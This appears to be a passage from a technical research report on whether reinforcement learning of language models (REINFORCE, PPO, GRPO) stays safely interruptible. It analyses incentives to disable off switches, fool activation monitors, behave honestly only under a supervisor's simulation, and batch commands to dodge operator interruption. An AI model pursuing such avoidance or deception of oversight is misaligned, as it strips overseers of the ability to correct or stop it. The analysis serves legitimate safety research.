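$$z_t\, \nabla \log I_\theta(h_t) + (1 - z_t)\, \nabla \log\big(1 - q I_\theta(h_t)\big)$$

If interruptions lower the score, this term favors weights that make the monitor less likely to react to the same text. Ordinary training code doesn't differentiate through the monitor, so it leaves this term out. The model is then not directly trained to fool a monitor of its activations, although it could still come to do so as a side effect of other changes.

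### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt's *modified-action Markov decision process* covers both kinds of monitor. It adds an action selection function, P_A(a | π, s), to an ordinary decision process. This function gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the behavior that results from P_A the *empirical policy*. The 2016 scheme is the special case in which P_A is the interruption operator, which mixes π with the interruption policy.

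Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the framework can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's activations or one who simulates the agent before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that modifications can create. With an *adversarial state incentive*, the learner prefers policies that lead to states where modifications matter less, for example by disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it prefers policies that avoid the modification in the current state, for example by making a network falsely appear interpretable to an overseer.

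For language models, the distinction between policy and state incentives depends on what counts as an action. An agent that writes a harmless-looking command to get past a filter is responding to a policy incentive if an action is a whole command. If an action is a single token, the incentive is a state incentive, because the agent is steering toward a history in which the filter doesn't react.

### Why the objective matters more than the on-policy label

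In the 2017 gridworld test by Leike and colleagues, the on-policy A2C learned to press the button that disables the interruption, while the off-policy Rainbow ignored the button. On-policy learning therefore seemed to be the source of the problem. Both agents used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

A2C had more to gain from the button than the 4-point difference that Leike and colleagues report. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 at the goal and has at most 100 steps. An interrupted agent stays where it is until the episode ends, so it scores −100. If the direct route took 10 steps, it would average ½ × 40 + ½ × (−100) = −30. A detour to the button that added 4 steps would raise the average to 36. The 4 points are probably the reward lost on the detour, because the paper's safety score counts only episodes without an interruption.

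Even an off-policy algorithm can take interruptions into account if its learning target covers several steps, because a longer target includes more of what actually happened, including forced actions. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several actual steps before it uses its estimate of the best next action. Leike and colleagues reduced this to one step because, in another of their grids, a three-step version quickly learned to take changes to its later actions into account. REINFORCE has the longest target, since it uses the actual result of the whole rollout.

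Langlois and Everitt therefore classify algorithms by their objectives. They compare three common objectives, which all lead to the same policy in an ordinary decision process but can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

*Reward maximization* means choosing the policy with the highest expected return, including the effects of modifications. Modifications therefore affect which policy is chosen, and both adversarial incentives can arise. *Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning, whose target uses the best next action. P_A, which describes the modifications, doesn't appear in this objective, so the solution is the policy that would be best without modifications.

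Under the remaining objective, *policy value*, an action's value is its reward plus the value of the next action under some policy. Langlois and Everitt point out that this is ambiguous when actions can be modified. If the next action comes from the virtual policy, the solution again ignores modifications, and the algorithm is Virtual Sarsa (Safe Sarsa in the 2016 paper). If it comes from the empirical policy, the algorithm is Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary Sarsa. It takes later modifications into account but chooses its current action as though nobody could modify it, so it has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. Some environments have no policy that satisfies this objective. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, an action looks best only while the agent isn't certain to choose it.

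Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so only their objectives can explain the difference.

### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in their environment where the agent chooses between simulation and reality. A supervisor aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits the scoring flaw. In simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3, and an abort earns −3. To guarantee exploration, the environment reverses the agent's choice between simulation and reality 10% of the time. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

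| Algorithm | Objective | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes |
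| Evolution strategies | Reward maximization | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An agent that chose reality and worked honestly would earn 1.8 on average, more than Q-learning or either version of Sarsa ended up earning. All three behaved honestly early in training, but only because of the order in which the code broke ties, and then learned policies that earned less. Empirical Sarsa predicted that it would be caught in reality and so stayed in simulation, but it never learned to avoid being caught by behaving well in simulation. Evolution strategies learned to do this but needed orders of magnitude more data.

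The results in the last column come from Langlois and Everitt's version of the off-switch grid. They recorded whether the trained agent was more likely to move toward the button or away from it at its first real choice. The plots average 15 runs per algorithm, although an appendix lists only 10.

Virtual Sarsa's result is less consistent than the table suggests. Its average probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training, and individual runs alternated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate of 0.1, which they had used because, with a decaying rate, the agent learned extremely slowly how much interruptions reduced its reward.

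An independent experiment by Richard Möhn shows that the effect of interruptions on learning depends heavily on what the interruption does. He trained Sarsa(λ), a multi-step version of Sarsa, and Q-learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, and interrupted them by ending the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right. The cart's average position shifted left under both algorithms, from −0.056 to −0.116 with Sarsa(λ) and from −0.074 to −0.160 with Q-learning.

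This doesn't contradict the theory, because ending the episode takes away all future reward without replacing any action. For Q-learning, the boundary at 1.0 is therefore part of the environment. Truncating a rollout and scoring it 0 works the same way. Möhn drew no firm conclusion from the shift because his results varied a lot between runs and he suspected his method still had flaws.

### Where REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO belong

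Langlois and Everitt didn't test PPO or GRPO, and they left a precise account of REINFORCE to future work. They tried REINFORCE on a one-step problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the environment favored whichever actions the policy gave low probability. The best response is to prefer the worst action. Evolution strategies learned roughly this policy and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54.

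The policy-gradient derivation suggests why. In this problem, the modification depends directly on the policy's probabilities, and REINFORCE leaves out the gradient term for that dependence. It therefore doesn't follow the gradient of the reward it receives.

If the trigger depends only on the text, REINFORCE with masked forced tokens follows the gradient of the interrupted objective, so it is a reward maximizer. If q also stays below 1 and the policy can set its probabilities separately for each history, reward maximization and empirical policy value lead to the same policy, because both favor the action with the highest Q_q at every history. REINFORCE with the mask therefore has the same goal as Empirical Sarsa, which disabled the off switch.

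The two objectives can favor different behavior when a supervisor simulates the policy, and in this case REINFORCE should behave like Empirical Sarsa. In the simulation, exploiting the flaw earns more reward than honest work, so REINFORCE would learn to exploit it there. Choosing reality would then lead to an abort, so REINFORCE would learn to choose the simulation.

This changes if the trainer adds the supervisor's test samples to the loss and gives them the real rollout's score. Honest behavior in the test would then get credit for reward the agent earned by exploiting the flaw in the real rollout. Like evolution strategies, REINFORCE would then reinforce passing the test dishonestly. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction, but the second is a reason to keep a monitor's test samples out of the loss.

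PPO also counts as a reward maximizer if the interruption trigger depends only on the text. Its value network learns from interrupted rollouts, so it predicts low scores wherever an interruption is likely and would lower the score, and actions that lead there get negative advantages. Clipping limits the size of each update but doesn't remove the effect of interruptions on the advantages.

GRPO has no value network and computes advantages directly from the scores of its rollouts, including interrupted ones. Its normalization reweights the rollouts, so it doesn't exactly follow the gradient of the interrupted objective, but it doesn't estimate what an interrupted rollout would have scored without the interruption. Samineni and colleagues argue that, with right-or-wrong scores, GRPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with correct answers as positive examples and wrong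 ones as negative. In this view, an interrupted rollout that scores 0 becomes a negative example from its first token, however good the work before the interruption was.

GRPO also keeps no estimates of action values, so it can't borrow Virtual Sarsa's repair as it stands.

### Do the exploration and convergence conditions hold for language models?

Even an algorithm with the right objective needs enough experience to reach its solution. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assume that training visits every state–action pair infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt note that random exploration doesn't guarantee this, because the modification can override exploratory actions too. If a monitor cancels every command of some type, no rollout includes the result of running one.

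Language models don't meet this condition even without interruptions. Two rollouts share a state only as long as their text is identical, so the prompt is the only state that reliably recurs. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9, a second rollout has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of matching the first one for 100 tokens, and about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of matching it for 200.

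The gridworlds are tiny by comparison. Leike and colleagues' grids have at most 100 cells and four actions. The button in the off-switch grid has two positions, so that grid has at most about 800 state–action pairs. A run of 10 million steps, the shorter of the two lengths Langlois and Everitt give, visits each pair more than 12,000 times on average.

Convergence theorems also don't establish how long learning takes. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategies had an incentive to deceive the supervisor from the start, but an experimenter who stopped training early would have missed the deception. Similarly, a language model that doesn't avoid interruptions after a short training run may have an objective that favors avoidance but not have learned to avoid them yet.

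Falling entropy can make a bias last. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and it usually falls as training shifts probability toward whatever scores best. The 2016 proofs also require the policy to become greedy eventually, but the agent must never stop exploring. In the database example, if the agent has learned to choose the live database only 1% of the time and interruptions then stop, the live database is again the better choice. But the expected gradient toward it is only about 0.002, compared with 0.05 when the agent chose it half the time. In a group of 64 rollouts, there is a 53% chance that none uses the live database, and such a group gives no evidence of whether the interruptions have stopped. Samplers that cut off unlikely tokens can remove the option altogether.

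Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of their gridworld runs partly because A2C's entropy occasionally collapsed.

A language model uses the same weights for every history, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated visits to any one history but can also spread avoidance. An agent that people often interrupt on live databases might also start avoiding live servers, where nobody has ever interrupted it.

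Shared weights also undermine part of the argument for Q-learning, which relies on each table entry moving toward its own target. In a network, an update for one history can make the model worse at another, and the most frequent histories influence the result most. Interruptions did not affect what Rainbow learned, even though it uses a network, but that result comes from a small grid. In a language model, the policy could still depend on q even if the trainer replaced Q_q with the correct uninterrupted values, because d_q(h) and 1 − q I(h) would still determine how much each history counts.

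## What do the KL penalty and group-normalized advantages change?

GRPO adds group-normalized advantages, and often a KL penalty, to plain REINFORCE. Neither addition makes training safely interruptible. The KL penalty reduces the effect of interruptions, but it reduces what the model learns from its rewards by the same factor. With group normalization, interrupting one rollout also changes how much the others in its group affect the update. The published analyses of GRPO used here don't cover interruptions, so the formulas and numbers that include them are original derivations.

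### The best policy under a KL penalty

On a single prompt, training with a KL penalty aims for the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof. Solving for π gives

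$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to earlier work in statistical physics and control theory and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

For a fixed β above zero, this policy is never greedy, because every answer the reference model might give keeps some probability. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores 1 while B scores 0.9. With β = 0.1, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.73 and scores 0.973 on average. Always choosing A would score 0.027 more, and further training doesn't close that gap.

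A model trained this way would therefore fail the 2016 definition even if nobody ever interrupted it, because that definition requires the gap to vanish. The benchmark has to change, and with a fixed penalty it is reasonable to require that training with interruptions lead to the KL-regularized optimum for the uninterrupted rewards.

### How interruptions move the optimum

Suppose an interruption hits answer y with probability q_y and the trainer scores interrupted answers 0. The average score of y falls to (1 − q_y)R(y). The objective depends on the scores only through their averages, so the optimum keeps its form and the log-odds of A against B become

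$$\log\frac{\pi_q(A)}{\pi_q(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{(1-q_A)R_A - (1-q_B)R_B}{\beta}$$

Subtracting the same expression without interruptions gives the change that they cause:

$$\Delta = \frac{q_B R_B - q_A R_A}{\beta}$$

Interruptions leave the odds unchanged only if they cost both answers the same average score.

If interruptions hit A 30% of the time and never hit B, A's average score falls to 0.7, below B's 0.9. At β = 0.1, the probability of A falls from 0.73 to 0.12. At β = 1, it falls only from 0.525 to 0.45. The stronger penalty limits the shift, but it also keeps the model from learning much of a preference for A. Whatever β is, the interruptions move the log-odds three times as far as the true difference in reward does, and in the opposite direction.

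The penalty also lets interruptions change the learned policy when they hit every answer with the same probability q. Such interruptions don't change the ranking of the answers, so a learner without a penalty would still end up with the best one. With the penalty, they multiply the reward term by 1 − q, which has the same effect as raising β to β/(1 − q). If interruptions hit both A and B 30% of the time, the probability of A at β = 0.1 falls from 0.73 to 0.67.

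These formulas treat a whole answer as one choice. For tasks with several steps, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the best policy has the same exponential form at each step, with the expected future value of an action in place of the reward. The value of a history h is then

$$V(h) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\big(Q(h,a)/\beta\big)$$

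where Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a there. An interruption that takes effect with probability q and leads to a score of 0 reduces the value of arriving at h to (1 − q)V(h), provided the trainer applies no penalty to forced tokens.

In the earlier database example, the agent chose the live database half the time and ran the fix there with probability 0.8. If that agent is the reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy without interruptions chooses the live database 98% of the time. When a monitor forces a rollback in half of the live attempts, that rate falls to 25%. At β = 1, it falls from 57% to 46%. The agent's own choice between running the fix and rolling back doesn't change, because the interruption comes before that choice and doesn't affect the value of either action.

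### Small penalties and no penalty

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the greedy policy for the interrupted rewards. At β = 0.04, the probability of A in the two-answer example already falls from 0.92 to 0.007.

Real models may not reach this optimum, because they can't represent every distribution over texts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that with a small β, such a model tends to collapse onto a few valid answers instead of keeping the reference model's variety. If this is right, interruptions could influence which answers the model keeps, because rarely interrupted answers would have higher average scores.

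*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for dropping the KL penalty in reasoning tasks. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so the policy shouldn't stray too far from such text. A rule-based verifier doesn't have this limit. The argument is weaker when rollouts are interrupted, because a score of 0 for an interrupted rollout doesn't show whether the work was any good.

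Samineni and colleagues drop the KL term from their analysis because, they argue, clipping already keeps the new policy close to the old one. But the old policy changes with every batch, so clipping limits how fast a model can learn to avoid interruptions without limiting the total change over training.

### GRPO has a different optimum

The exponential formula gives the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, which isn't quite what GRPO maximizes. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive GRPO's *stationary policies*, which the GRPO objective would leave unchanged if they also generated the rollouts. Ignoring clipping, they find two differences from the exponential formula.

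One concerns the penalty. GRPO's estimate has the right average value when the current model wrote the rollouts, but its gradient is the gradient of the *reverse* divergence, which swaps the roles of the trained model and the reference. The other concerns the division by the standard deviation. With very large groups, a stationary policy satisfies

$$\pi(y)\left[1 - \frac{R(y) - \bar R}{\beta\,\sigma}\right] = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

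for every answer it might give, where R(y) is the answer's average score, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of scores under π itself. The effective penalty is therefore βσ. As the scores become more alike, the penalty counts for less relative to the reward.

With two answers and fixed scores, group normalization cancels out the size of the gap between the scores, so GRPO learns the same preference for the better answer whether it leads by 0.1 or by 0.001. Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer always gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), and they suggest that at the common setting of β = 0.04, the learned policy may mostly reflect the reward.

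Random interruptions add noise to A's score, which increases σ. The next table applies the stationary conditions to the two-answer example, with A interrupted 30% of the time.

| Training objective | β | Probability of A without interruptions | Probability of A with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward with KL penalty | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Expected reward with KL penalty | 1 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
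| GRPO, very large groups | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.015 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

With very large groups, GRPO switches from favoring A to favoring B much more sharply than the exponential formula predicts. With groups of two, it still favors A, even though B now has the higher average score. The normalized advantages in a pair are +1 for the higher score and −1 for the lower one, regardless of the size of the gap, and A still scores higher than B 70% of the time. Groups of two would also favor B if A were interrupted more than half the time.

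This result shows that with scores between 0 and 1, GRPO and the interrupted objective can rank answers differently, but it doesn't make small groups safe.

This disagreement disappears when the only scores are 0 and 1. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) proves that GRPO then maximizes an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, for any group size. The proof carries over to interruptions if the trainer masks forced tokens and "correct" means "scored 1". On any one prompt, GRPO then pushes the model in the direction of the interrupted objective's gradient. It differs only in how hard it pushes on each prompt and in how that push balances against the KL penalty.

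### One interruption changes the whole group

Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed and score 1, while the other four fail and score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so successes get an advantage of +1 and failures get −1. If an operator interrupts two rollouts that would have succeeded, the trainer can score them 0, score them 0 but mask them after computing the advantages, or exclude them before computing the advantages.

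| Treatment of the two interrupted rollouts | Two remaining successes | Four failures | Interrupted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Scored 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Scored 0, masked after normalization | +1.73 | −0.58 | no update |
| Excluded before normalization | +1.41 | −0.71 | no update |

Scoring the two interrupted rollouts 0 makes the update discourage them instead of reinforcing them. It also increases the weight of the other successes by 73% and reduces the weight of the failures by 42%, although none of those six rollouts was interrupted. GRPO therefore fails the single-update test adapted from El Mhamdi and colleagues for both interrupted and uninterrupted rollouts.

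Masking after normalization stops the update from directly making the interrupted rollouts less likely, but their rewards still affect the other rollouts' advantages. The remaining advantages no longer add up to zero, because the two successes at +1.73 outweigh the four remaining failures at −0.58. If interruptions tend to occur during one kind of behavior, the kept rollouts contain less of it, and the positive total makes the other kinds more likely.

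Excluding the rollouts before normalizing restores the balance. The advantages still differ from +1 and −1 because the group now has two successes in six rollouts instead of four in eight.

Masking after normalization is easy to implement. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did it for another purpose, computing advantages on full groups and then removing either all the successes or all the failures before the update. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 28.8% to 36.4% with normal training, to 35.0% when it learned only from failures, and to 34.0% when it learned only from successes. A model can thus learn a good deal from negative advantages alone, so the −0.58 left on an interrupted rollout is not harmless.

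The exact values depend on the software. *SPPO* (2026) gives the standard deviation with a sample-size correction, dividing the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of rollouts. This changes ±1 to ±0.94, +1.73 to +1.62, and −0.58 to −0.54.

Interruptions matter most in groups whose rollouts would otherwise all get the same score. If all eight rollouts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the trainer scores one of them 0 because of an interruption, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. If only one of eight would have succeeded and an operator interrupts it, every advantage becomes zero, including the +2.65 that rollout would have received. Larger groups reduce the effect of a single interruption when scores are mixed. With 32 successes in 64 rollouts, interrupting one success changes the other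 advantages by only about 3%. But in a group of 64 successes, a single interrupted rollout gets −7.94.

### Uniform interruptions change which prompts count

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update from one group with right-or-wrong scores. If k of G rollouts succeed, the update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

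where s̄₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability of the successes, and s̄₋ is the same average for the failures. The size of the update depends on how evenly the scores split. This formula leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and GRPO's averaging over tokens.

Averaged over very large groups, the update on a prompt with success rate p becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\, \nabla p$$

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also derives it. The factor before ∇p determines how strongly GRPO responds to a possible improvement on that prompt.

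Suppose interruptions hit every rollout with probability q, regardless of its content, and the trainer scores the interrupted ones 0. The recorded success rate falls to s = (1 − q)p, so the update becomes

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}\, \nabla p$$

The following table gives the effect of interrupting half of all rollouts. The last column uses the exact average for groups of eight.

| Success rate p | Factor without interruptions | Factor with half interrupted | Change, large groups | Change, groups of eight |
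|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 1.01 | −70% | −60% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.15 | −42% | −45% |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 2.29 | −31% | −47% |

Without interruptions, GRPO gives the easy and the hard prompt equal weight. With half the rollouts interrupted, it gives the hard prompt 2.3 times as much weight as the easy one in large groups, and the shift is smaller in groups of eight. Because all prompts update the same model parameters, even interruptions unrelated to the model's behavior can change what it learns.

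Normalization causes this by scaling the scores in every group to a variance of 1. Interruptions add variance unrelated to answer quality. They account for 91% of the variance on the easy prompt and 53% on the hard one, so after scaling, less of the signal from the answers remains on the easy prompt.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) presents the equal treatment of prompts as a feature of normalization. It finds that, to a first approximation, dividing by the standard deviation puts the KL-regularized optimum at the same distance from the starting model for every prompt that the model solves sometimes but not always. Interrupting half the rollouts would make these distances unequal. By the same approximation, the distance would fall to 9% of its former value on the easy prompt and 47% on the hard one.

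In a finite group, all rollouts can score the same, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick call such a group *silent* and put the rate at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. Mu and colleagues found that with eight rollouts per problem, only 46.9% of problems in one popular dataset and 27.1% in another produced mixed scores.

At a success rate of either 0.9 or 0.1, 43% of groups of eight are silent, meaning that all their rollouts get the same reward and so have zero advantage. If half the rollouts are interrupted and counted as failures, this share falls to 1% on the easy prompt and rises to 66% on the hard one. The easy prompt then nearly always produces an update, but much of the contrast is between rollouts that finished and rollouts that didn't. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards silent groups and samples replacements,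 would keep these mixed-reward groups even if interruptions caused all the failures.

The remedy for the hard prompt is to sample more rollouts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 36 rollouts to achieve 95% of the large-group gradient at a success rate of 0.1, and 69 at a success rate of 0.05. Interrupting half the rollouts lowers a prompt's success rate from 0.1 to 0.05, so the group would have to be nearly twice as large to still reach 95%.

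*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that when silent groups are discarded, the advantages in the remaining groups are biased estimates, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. Interruptions change which groups are silent, so they also change this bias.

### Where repeated updates lead

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies GRPO as a series of rounds. In each round, the model generates rollouts, the trainer computes advantages from the current success rate, and the next model is the exact KL-regularized optimum for those advantages. With right-or-wrong scores, the success rate p_n on a prompt follows

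$$p_n = \left[1 + \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero (not the clipping limit). A *fixed point* is a success rate that this formula maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than p_ref, as long as p_ref lies strictly between 0 and 1. He also shows that the rates need not settle: convergence to a given fixed point is guaranteed only under conditions on β and the starting rate.

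With uniform interruptions, s = (1 − q)p_{n−1} replaces p_{n−1} inside the square root, and the exponent is multiplied by 1 − q. For β = 1 and a reference success rate of 0.5, the success rate climbs to almost 1 without interruptions. With half the rollouts interrupted, it settles at about 0.74, even when measured on uninterrupted rollouts.

This happens because the effective penalty is βσ. Without interruptions, σ shrinks as the model approaches perfect scores, so the penalty weakens. Interruptions keep many scores at 0, which keeps σ, and therefore the penalty, large. At more common values of β, this matters only for prompts that the reference model almost never solves. With β = 0.1 and a reference success rate of 0.001, the model settles at 0.957 instead of almost 1.

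Selective interruptions do more damage. In Mroueh's formula for the policy, all correct answers to a prompt get the same multiplier, so two correct answers keep the relative odds that the reference model gave them. If interruptions hit only one of these answers, with probability q, a round of training reduces its log-odds against the other by

$$\frac{q}{\beta\sqrt{s(1-s)+\varepsilon}}$$

compared with the reference model. Here s is the overall share of rollouts that score 1. The square root is at most about 0.5, so the reduction is at least about 2q/β. Without normalization it would be q/β. With q = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the odds of the interrupted answer fall by a factor of at least 400 with normalization, and by a factor of 20 without it.

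Mroueh tested his theory by training a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with groups of 16 and β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate quickly reached 1 on some problems, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on those the reference model never solved. This resembles the predicted pattern, but at β = 0.1 the formula predicts a success rate close to 1 on nearly every problem the reference model can ever solve. The gap is unsurprising, since the model trained for one pass over different problems, and Mroueh attributes it to computational and statistical errors. The fixed points are therefore better evidence of which way training pushes the success rate than of where a real run will stop.

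### Dropping the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They argue that the division gives too much weight to very easy or very hard prompts.

This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's finding that groups with nearly equal scores produce small updates. Dr. GRPO's update is proportional to σ² and GRPO's to σ, so both shrink as the scores become more alike, but GRPO's shrinks less.

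Without division by the group's standard deviation, uniform interruptions with probability q multiply the gradient by 1 − q on every prompt. Interrupting half the rollouts halves every update and leaves the balance between prompts unchanged, so a higher learning rate can compensate. A KL penalty complicates this because it doesn't shrink with the reward term. Interruptions that depend on what the model does still cause bias, and a single interruption still changes the group mean.

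Without division by the standard deviation, an interrupted rollout scored 0 in the group of eight successes would get an advantage of −0.875 instead of −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns more generally that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make gradients unstable.

Dr. GRPO also simplifies the theory. Bay and Yearick show that its advantages equal those of RLOO, an older method, up to a constant factor. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, which gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. Vojnovic and Yun find that if GRPO drops the division and uses the ordinary KL divergence, its optimum is similar to the exponential one. The log-odds formula then applies almost unchanged, with the rewards multiplied by 1 − 1/G.

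Later results conflict on whether dropping the division improves performance. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that normalization generally led to worse final results on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 artificial prompts, each represented by a single adjustable number, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Using the Big-Math success rates, they calculate that the division raises the share of gradient weight on extremely easy or hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. Whether this shift is a bias or a benefit depends on how much a developer values progress on hard prompts.

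Random outcomes are a better reason to drop the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict uncertain events and rewarded them based on the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. GRPO made them overconfident because normalization overstated the advantage of extreme predictions. Without the division, the advantages were approximately unbiased and the models were well calibrated. Interruptions also make a given answer's score random, and the reversed preference in groups of two has a similar cause. Nobody appears to have tested whether dropping the division reduces the bias from interruptions in a language model.

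### Where real training departs from the formulas

Mroueh leaves out clipping and calls this the main limitation of his analysis. Vojnovic and Yun also leave it out. The omission can matter when the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts.

The position of the KL term also varies. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that a penalty inside the reward is normalized along with the score, while a penalty added afterwards isn't. Interruptions change the scale of both the score and the penalty when the penalty is inside the reward, but change the balance between them when it is added afterwards, as in the fixed-point calculations.

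GRPO's original loss also averages over the tokens of each rollout, a step that none of the formulas include. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that this makes each token of a short answer count for more. Interrupted rollouts are often short. In one that stops after 500 tokens with an advantage of −0.58, each token gets four times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token failure with the same advantage. Early interruptions would therefore discourage the steps before them especially strongly. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the length bias minor in ordinary GRPO because the contributions of positive and negative rollouts roughly balance. Interruptions scored 0 could upset that balance by adding short rollouts with negative advantages.

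The largest departure from the formulas arises because all answers share the model's weights, whereas the formulas adjust each answer's probability separately. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the consequences in models that answer questions with a search engine. By step 140 of training, about 60% of the wrong rollouts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct rollout. GRPO penalized those good searches because the final answers were wrong. Late in training, a single update made the correct rollouts less likely on more than half of the questions tested, and training eventually collapsed.

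If an operator interrupts a rollout that would have succeeded and the trainer scores it 0, an advantage of +1.73 on the remaining successes doesn't guarantee that the model becomes more likely to repeat them. This problem has been traced to failed rollouts that resemble successful ones and to which the model gives low probability. The interrupted rollout has the same kind of good beginning as those failures.

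## How do the frequency and placement of interruptions shift the learned policy?

If interrupted rollouts score 0, training favors the behavior that loses the least reward to interruptions. The favored behavior depends on how often interruptions happen and when in a rollout they occur. The calculations for the patterns below are original to this report. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from experiments that truncated rollouts at a length limit, mostly to make reasoning models write less.

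### Three patterns of interruption

Suppose an agent has a method that takes n steps, such as tool calls, and succeeds with probability p if uninterrupted. The method's average score depends on the pattern of interruptions.

| Pattern | Average score | What training favors |
|---|---|---|
| The same chance q for every rollout, whatever it contains | (1 − q)p | The most successful method, as without interruptions |
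| The same chance q at every step | (1 − q)ⁿp | Shorter methods |
| A chance q on each visit to certain states, which the method visits m times | (1 − q)ᵐp | Methods that visit those states less often |

Interruptions that are independent of behavior don't change which method scores best, although with a KL penalty or group normalization they still change how strongly training responds to each prompt. Such interruptions are rarer than they may seem, because an operator who stops an agent at random times interrupts long rollouts more often than short ones. To treat all methods alike, the operator would have to interrupt each rollout with the same probability, regardless of its length.

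Stopping at random times amounts to a constant chance of interruption per step. At 1% per step, a 50-step method survives 61% of the time and a 200-step method 13%. If the short method succeeds 30% of the time and the long one 90%, their average scores are

$$0.3 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 0.99^{200} \approx 0.12$$

The short method scores higher, although without interruptions it would fail seven times as often as the long method. The long method scores higher only if the chance of interruption is below about 0.73% per step.

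A constant chance q of interruption at each step changes the objective in the same way as discounting the final score by a factor of 1 − q per step. The objective is therefore discounted even if the trainer sets γ = 1. If q is 1%, ten extra steps are worth taking only if they raise the success rate by more than a tenth of its value. An agent that could go from 80% to 85% by spending ten steps on tests would score higher by skipping them. It could also pack several commands into one tool call, which would give the operator fewer chances to interrupt.

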